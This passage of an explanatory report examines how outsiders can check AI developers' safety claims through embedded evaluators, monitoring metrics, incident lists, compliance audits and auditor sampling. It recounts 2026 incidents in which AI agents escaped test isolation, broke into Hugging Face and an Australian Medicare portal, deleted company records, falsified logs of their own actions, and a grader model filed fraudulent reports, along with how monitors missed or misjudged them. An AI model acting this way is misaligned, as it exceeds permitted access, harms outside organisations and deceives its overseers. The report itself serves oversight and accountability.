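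A company loses little by refusing an assessment. Under the pilot's terms, a company could withdraw without bad publicity. Anthropic would find it more embarrassing to end an arrangement that it has announced publicly, especially after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. METR can test publicly available models without the developer's help, as it did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but it needs a company's cooperation to examine internal incidents and training, on which its most valuable assessments depend.

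Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The embedded evaluators have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners represent a regulator and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, EconoTimes reports.

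### Whether employees can speak freely

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak candidly. METR's 2025 interviews relied largely on volunteers, and people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer.

A company may legitimately fire someone for improperly sharing secrets, even with a trusted evaluator, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish a disclosure it didn't like. Outsiders could seldom tell which had happened without seeing the messages and the policies in force at the time.

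The possibility alone may make employees careful about what they tell an evaluator. An agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this problem by stating in advance what employees may discuss, which channels they may use, and how the company will protect them if they follow the rules.

### Assessments that miss the relevant harm

An independent, well-informed assessment can still address the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of assessments could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or even protect AI companies more than the public. The group cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

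METR concentrates on catastrophic risks and loss of control, which are important but probably not what a Quillon customer will worry about first. A model could pass every review described here and still buy the wrong plane ticket or send a customer's address to a fraudulent shop. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, for instance, did not try to cover everyday mistakes, political bias or help with biological weapons. A developer that cites a METR review of the underlying model as evidence that its browser agent is reliable would be applying the result well beyond its scope.

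Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only an agent's model may miss the effect of the scaffold, the software around the model. A good scaffold could even let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. According to EconoTimes, testing a complete agent remains expensive and the methods are still developing. Solaiman also said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare.

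## Monitoring and isolation: what the agent incidents of 2026 revealed

Outside evaluators usually see an agent for a few days or weeks. The rest of the time, developers rely on monitoring to notice problems and on isolation to contain a model while they test it. Claim 9 on the Quillon page is that the company monitors agent activity around the clock. A company could truthfully write this even if one program scanned a tenth of its logs and sent the alerts to an inbox that nobody checked on weekends.

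### Four measures of monitoring

| Measure | Definition | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of agent activity that the monitoring examines | A count of all agent sessions and of those monitored |
| Detection rate | The share of misbehaviour in monitored activity that it catches | A set of known cases, including some that the monitoring missed |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless activity that it flags | Human review of the alerts, and the number of harmless sessions |
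| Response time | The time from the misbehaviour until someone stops it | The times of the action, the alert and the intervention |

A claim that gives only one of these can mislead. Suppose Quillon handles a million sessions a month and misbehaves in 1,000 of them. The company monitors 90% of sessions. In those, it catches 80% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. It therefore catches 720 of the 1,000 cases, or 72%, but could advertise a catch rate of 80%. Its staff also have to sort the 720 real alerts from about 900 false ones. If that takes them three days, they will identify many of the real cases too late to prevent harm.

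All the evidence in the table is in the company's own records, so these are grade 3 claims (checkable with granted access). Customers sometimes get a partial view. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of product documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Customers can receive the alerts for their own projects and review them to work out how many were false. But they cannot count the problems that produced no alert, or see other customers' projects or OpenAI's internal agents.

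In 2026, several incidents involving AI agents led companies to publish details they normally keep private. The agents were in internal training, testing or research, so the incidents are better evidence about how companies monitor and isolate their own models than about any product on sale.

| Incident | Agents gained access | Developer identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
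| Anthropic's first three cases | April (earliest) | 24 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work without open internet access or contact with other agents. The agents got around both limits and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

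Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted OpenAI to investigate. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

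OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings long before that. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and made some fixes, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

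Claim 9 would have been accurate throughout these weeks. The alerts arrived, but people misjudged them, so a response time measured only until someone read the alert would have looked good but been of little use.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack. In its preliminary experiments, using a product's standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is relevant to customers, but OpenAI ran the experiments after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

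### What METR checked

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the outside check on the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

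Under the agreed scope, METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes. It also had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. The account of the warnings in May, June and July is therefore OpenAI's own. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI could have left out other embarrassing facts.

METR checked whether its records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After METR pointed out that set's limits, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a larger set of 1,196. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured just over 90% of the activity.

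The accuracy of the records is less certain. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs or different attempts, but outsiders cannot check this without the records.

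METR also had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR caught several errors in that analysis, expects that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, had left the connection open.

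Anthropic gave the models false information about their isolation, which it believed to be true. It acknowledges that checking every internet connection beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face's discovery of the July break-in helped OpenAI identify that incident, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review.

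In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It came across the set while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation, so preparing for outside review led to a finding before the investigation began.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

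Finding all four known cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because a search that misses half of all cases could do the same. If a search catches each case with probability p, it catches all four with probability p⁴, which is still 5% when p is about 0.47. The calculation assumes that the known cases are typical, but Anthropic knew about them when it ran the search, and any cases that remain hidden are probably harder to find.

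Anthropic also tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterward missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The monitor had treated as correct the model's written conclusion that its environment was simulated. Three cases are too few to calculate a detection rate, but disclosing a miss is more informative than making a general promise to monitor.

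The company's explanation changed as well. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at a real company, whereas in July it had mentioned only stolen credentials and access to a database.

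Evaluators who run their own tests do not have to wait for such disclosures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test the institute ran itself, with internet access deliberately provided.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, so OpenAI was in effect relying on it to stay within the limits of the websites it visited. Instead, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

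Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI did not inform the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

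OpenAI's monitoring and review eventually found this incident without outside help. The affected government made the delay public in November, when it released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. These included evidence that OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent its email. A private company in the same position could have kept this correspondence to itself.

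OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia can compare that statement with its own server logs, but the public has to trust one organisation or the other.

### OpenAI's list of incidents

OpenAI started a regular list of agent incidents after outsiders exposed one it had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar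 to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents under new rules in mid-September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 by 16 October. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and in another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. An automated grader, a model that scores other models' work, did not consistently mark the agent down for the download. OpenAI said it had since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of this traffic had not been monitored before.

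In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. Forlini cites this as an example of why relying on AI models to grade other models' training runs can be a problem. A company may also miss incidents if the model checking for them reports falsely, which could leave gaps in its incident list.

A voluntary list is good evidence that the incidents on it happened, since companies rarely invent such failures. It can also reveal types of misbehaviour that other developers should look for. But it does not show how common such incidents are. The concentration of incidents in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse then, or that its reviewers searched those months more thoroughly. A company that barely monitors its agents could publish an empty list and look safer than OpenAI.

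Outsiders also need enough detail to match a listed incident with one they know about. OpenAI did not name the government website in the hospital data case, so a health agency that had noticed a suspicious download could not easily tell whether it was the same event. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* separately lists 44 cases so far, but it is not a count of what OpenAI's list missed, because it isn't limited to one company and includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention.

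### Estimating what monitoring missed

Two separate sources of reports can give a rough estimate of the incidents that neither has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose that in one year a company's monitoring finds 40 incidents, outsiders report 10, and 4 appear in both sets:

1. Monitoring caught 4 of the 10 incidents that outsiders reported, or 40%.
2. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 finds are 40% of the total.
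3. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 10 / 4 = 100.
4. The two sources found 46 different incidents between them (40 + 10 − 4), so about 54 remain unknown.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four matches. With two, it would be 200, and with six, about 67.

It also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that monitoring is equally likely to catch an incident whether or not an outsider reports it. This is probably false. People inside and outside the company are likely to notice an agent that deletes a database or causes an outage, but they may all miss one that quietly copies a file. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records a conspicuous case, which became known because developers lost their data.

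For example, suppose there are 250 incidents. Fifty are conspicuous. Monitoring catches 20 of these and outsiders report 10, with 4 in both groups. The other 200 are quiet. Monitoring catches 20 of these and outsiders notice none. The company would still see 40 incidents from monitoring, 10 from outsiders and 4 in both groups, and would still estimate a total of 100. But its monitoring would have caught only 16% of incidents, rather than the estimated 40%.

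Other kinds of dependence can distort the result in either direction. If monitoring blocks an attack immediately, outsiders have nothing to report, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. If outsiders learn of an incident only because the company tells them, counting them as a second source makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The outsiders' count would therefore have to exclude the Medicare breach and the Anthropic cases that the affected organisations had not noticed.

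### How to make monitoring claims checkable

An evaluator with access to the logs could measure coverage by comparing the number of monitored sessions with a separate record, such as the computing bill. The evaluator could also look for missed incidents by reading a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. If 3,000 such sessions contained no misbehaviour, the rate of missed cases would be below about 0.1%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for approval prompts. There could still be up to 1,000 missed cases in a million sessions.

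This requires trustworthy logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to incident investigators on request. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also called for investigations to cover which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. METR's own six days at OpenAI covered only part of that work.

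An evaluator could measure the detection rate and the response time together by staging harmless imitations of misbehaviour, without warning the staff who handle alerts, and recording which ones they caught and how quickly they acted. If they caught 90 out of 100, the detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. Evaluators embedded in a company can also test its monitoring by trying to evade it under controlled conditions. Either way, the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the evaluator thought to try. Anthropic, for instance, had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

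A business that receives OpenAI's safety alerts could run a small version of this test. It could set up a project with dummy data, have an agent delete files it had been told to keep, and wait for an alert. One missed alert would refute a claim that monitoring catches every such case. But even if the alert came quickly, the business would learn little about how OpenAI monitors its own research.

A duty to report incidents would limit a company's freedom to decide what is worth disclosing, as OpenAI did with the wiki. The rules would have to define an incident and set a deadline. A limit of three days from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach. It could even reward companies for not looking for incidents. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a minimum standard for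 monitoring.

Reports from affected parties would help check the company's reports. A regulator or other trusted body could collect both in confidence, with dates, the systems involved and any identifying traces, and look for matches. It would learn of incidents that the company had missed or left out, without publishing the victims' names. The comparison would still miss incidents that neither side had noticed, so the evaluator would also need to sample the logs.

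## Compliance certificates and company accounts: what an auditor's signature covers

Claim 10 on the Quillon page, that the company holds a SOC 2 Type II certificate, is the only one of the ten that involves an outside auditor's signature. The auditor saw records that customers never will, so the signature could in principle support claims at grade 3 (checkable with granted access). How much it supports depends on what the company asked the auditor to examine.

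### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Accountants carry out SOC 2 examinations under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. They examine a company's controls, which are routine safeguards such as cancelling an employee's access on the day they leave. The controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The company decides which of these the report will cover. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), a guide for clients, tells companies to list the systems to be evaluated and define the criteria as part of their planning.

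METR, the nonprofit that reviews AI companies, has had such an examination itself. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, in the security category only. METR wrote the description of the system and chose the criteria. The report excludes METR's developer sandboxes and non-production accounts, as well as the controls at Amazon, which hosts the platform. These exclusions are ordinary, but at an AI developer the same scope could leave out the internal test environments where several of the 2026 incidents began.

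METR's report is Type 1, so the auditor judged whether the controls were suitably designed on one day, 1 August 2025. The opinion holds only if the controls also operated effectively and Amazon did its part, and the auditor tested neither. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which can be short. A Type 2 report from the materials software company QuesTek (2025) covers three months, from November 2023 to February 2024.

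METR has put its report online, but the auditor's letter restricts its use to METR, its business partners, current and prospective users of the platform, their advisers, and regulators, all with enough knowledge to understand it. Many companies show their reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. A Quillon customer could reasonably ask for Quillon's report, but the owner of a website that Quillon visits probably could not.

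Strictly speaking, the certification in claim 10 doesn't exist. The AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, and *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, makes the same point to accountants. The report contains an auditor's opinion, which may be qualified, and a Type 2 report also lists the tests and any controls that failed them. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a report even when the report is unflattering.

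A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation must adopt a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. The company defines which activities and systems the certificate covers, and explains in writing which of the standard's suggested controls it uses and which it leaves out. A certification body first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

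Neither examination requires the auditor to attack the agent. An auditor might confirm that the company reviews its prompt-injection risks every quarter, as its policy requires, without testing whether the agent obeys instructions planted in a web page. The company's records could be in perfect order even if its agent readily obeys such instructions.

A newer scheme does involve testing agents. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes that the AICPA and a company called AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai heads a firm that sells AI assurance, so has a commercial interest in it, but doesn't oversell the scheme and writes that better methods cannot by themselves guarantee a credible result.

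The claim to have passed an audit therefore needs a separate grade from the claims that readers tend to infer from it.

| Claim | What would settle it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| We hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. | The certification body's register, or its answer to an enquiry | 1 |
| We have a SOC 2 Type 2 report. | The report, which the company controls, and confirmation from the firm that signed it | 3 |
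| Our controls worked from January to June. | Company records for the whole period, and tests of a sample | 3 |
| Our agent always asks before it pays. | Tests of the agent, which neither audit requires | 2 |

### Signatures without enough work behind them

In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing compliance audits, of faking much of what it sold. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., the main allegations are that Delve produced near-identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and sent clients to overseas firms that approved reports without proper checks.

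Delve denied this. In a reply on 20 March, it said its templates were only starting points, overlap between reports was normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls, and clients could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that in April the founders called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign" and said they contained fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. By then the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

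These reports do not establish fraud. Some people suspected that the author had links to a competitor, and Sherry thought parts of the post read as if AI had written them. The clients' actions are better documented. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its materials. The dictation company Wispr Flow announced that an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation". Many companies would find such gaps if they looked, so this only weakly supports the allegations. But it means Wispr Flow's customers could not safely have inferred good practice from its compliance documents.

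Accountants were worried about the market before the posts appeared. Dozens of vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or hours. Most cannot sign the reports, so they refer clients to accounting firms, some of which sign very large numbers. Journal of Accountancy quotes Terry O'Brien, a director at Desai's firm Schellman, saying that any five reports from such a firm can be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". The article also warns that a rushed examiner may take the client's word where the standards call for more thorough procedures.

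A template is hard to spot in a single report. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for accountants who review other firms' work. Reading one file is often not enough, so a reviewer who sees signs of trouble may compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the firm has probably not followed professional standards. Customers can seldom make this comparison because each normally sees only its own suppliers' reports. The Delve allegations emerged after someone sent clients a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but said it did not affect the reports' validity.

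The same failure has occurred in financial audits. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. The filings carried a real signature from a registered auditor, but according to the SEC, the firm's staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies.

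### How auditors check company accounts

An auditor of financial statements has much better material to work from than a reader of a model card does. The company must give the auditor access to its ledgers, contracts and bank records, and an auditor who cannot get them can withhold a clean opinion. Nobody can read every transaction at a large company, so the auditor tests the controls over how staff record them, examines the largest and riskiest items, and samples the rest.

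Some of the strongest evidence comes from outside the company. The auditor asks a bank to confirm an account balance, or asks customers how much they owe. The auditor has to control the exchange, because if the company supplies the bank's address or passes on the reply, a dishonest finance department can forge the reply.

Personal liability gives executives a reason to care about the answers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must certify its accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones can carry up to 20 years in prison. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board inspects firms with at least 100 public company clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years, and the law requires a public report on each inspection.

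The most closely watched figure in these reports is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed without enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
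| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

For the Big Four firms combined, the rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. It is higher at other firms, and the PCAOB put it at 39% across all the firms it inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025.

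A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) faults three of 64 audits but finds no incorrect opinion among them. In one of the three, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices a client used to record revenue in certain business units, and one of its samples was too small.

The rates also don't describe a typical audit, because inspectors mostly pick cases that look risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked the other four. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. The 12 random audits were clean, but that would be quite possible even if a fifth of the firm's audits had serious deficiencies.

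The improvement itself is in dispute. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14–17% rather than 8%. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. But inspectors may also have picked different kinds of audit, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

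Enforcement also declined. The PCAOB's penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Firms can challenge findings in a draft inspection report, but those exchanges are secret by law, so the public cannot find out whether the board removed any findings. The blog post calls its explanation speculative. A public inspector is valuable, but outsiders still have to judge whether it is doing its job.

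### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to approve its 2019 accounts. About €1.9 billion was supposed to be in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that the documents showing the balances were false and that Wirecard was not a client. The company then admitted that the money probably did not exist.

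EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years before that. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums that Wirecard said it held there, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. But asking the bank directly might have exposed the problem much earlier. The later requests to the Philippine banks worked because the banks had their own records and no reason to protect Wirecard.

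A developer that forwards a summary of its own red-team test puts its customers in a similar position. If the testing firm is free to answer, customers should question it directly, using contact details they found independently.

### What 59 records can prove

Auditors' sampling methods can transfer almost unchanged to claims about how a company supervises its agents. Suppose Quillon's developer states that a person approved every high-risk action its agents took in October, and there were 12,000 such actions. An auditor could check as follows:

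1. The auditor obtains the log of all 12,000 actions and uses a random number generator to pick 59.
2. For each one, the auditor looks for evidence that a named person approved the action before it happened. A record without that evidence is an exception.
3. If 5% of all the actions were exceptions, each record drawn would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance of drawing 59 clean records would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%.
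4. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1%, just too high.

This is an exact version of the 3/n rule used earlier for approval prompts. The result supports a weaker claim than the developer made, because almost 600 of the 12,000 actions could still have gone ahead without approval. Lowering the limit to 1% would require checking 299 records. A single exception would disprove the developer's claim about "every" action and raise the upper limit on the exception rate to nearly 8%. To allow for one exception and still support a rate below 5%, an auditor would have to plan from the start to check 93 records.

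The calculation assumes that every action had an equal chance of selection, so the auditor needs the complete log. If the developer removed 1,000 unapproved actions and handed over the other 11,000, the auditor would find no unapproved actions in a sample of any size. An export that accidentally skipped one server could have the same effect.

To test for missing entries, the auditor has to start from a record kept by someone other than the developer. For payments, the auditor could pick some from the card processor's list and look for each one in the developer's log. Checking only logged actions against approvals would never reveal an action missing from the log.

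The auditor should also check the "high-risk" label by sampling actions classified as routine, since a large transfer that the agent's software misclassified would not be among the 12,000. An approval on file may not show that anyone reviewed the request. An employee who approved 400 requests in an hour can hardly have read them, even if the records are complete.

### What transfers to red-teaming and monitoring

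Auditors could use the same sampling for claims 8 and 9, drawing at random from the flaws marked as fixed and from the monitoring alerts. An executive could sign both claims and accept liability for false statements. These measures don't require a new science of AI evaluation, and they would let outsiders rely much less on the company's summary and more on its records.

As Cotra noted, AI evaluators lack the established rules that financial auditors use. Accounting standards specify when a sale counts as revenue, so two auditors with the same contract should reach similar answers. No comparable rule defines a "serious flaw" in an agent, so Quillon's developer could make claim 8 true by rating every unfixed flaw as moderate. An auditor could confirm that the company had applied its own definition consistently, but this would give readers little reassurance if the definition were bad.

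A bank balance on 31 December stays the same however long the auditor takes to confirm it, but findings about an agent can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated checks of the parts that change quickly. Claims about past events, such as whether someone approved a particular payment in October, are easier to audit than claims about ability because the answer won't change.

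Outsiders can confirm only some of an agent's actions. When Quillon pays a shop, the shop and the bank both have records, and the shop would complain if the money didn't arrive. When an agent reads a private file and does nothing visible with it, the only evidence may be the developer's log. That log may be unreliable, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of the record of their actions. A developer could reduce this weakness by having an outside company store a copy of the log as the agent writes it. Nobody could then quietly edit entries the company had already received, but the log would still lack any actions the software never recorded.

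### When the audited company pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, for both accounts and SOC 2 reports, so the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that might lose the client. An auditor can avoid them without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting an explanation without asking for the supporting document, or drawing a smaller sample.

Tool vendors also have a stake in SOC 2 examinations. An accounting firm that gets most of its work through one vendor may worry more about displeasing the vendor than about displeasing any single client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that make them financially dependent on a vendor or give it control over the examination's scope, timing or access to evidence.

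Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but auditors are also subject to other checks. At US public companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, investors can sue it, and the PCAOB can penalize it. Few of these checks apply to AI evaluators. Desai points out that the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to outside assessments, did not specify who is qualified to carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review.

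Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The dispute over the PCAOB's latest results is a reason to protect such a body from political pressure, but it hardly undermines the case for having one.

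A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

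A similar fund for AI audits could collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors, so that developers could not choose a lenient firm. The repeat measurements would be harder to arrange. Pollution inspectors could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but a second evaluator of an AI agent might find that the developer had already replaced it. The fund would therefore have to pay for preserving the tested version and its records as well as for the audit.

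## Vehicle emissions and app privacy labels: testing a product against its label

Auditors start from a company's records. For some products, outsiders don't need those records because they can test the product itself and compare the result with what its maker declared. Researchers have done this with diesel car emissions and app privacy labels.

### How Volkswagen passed the official test

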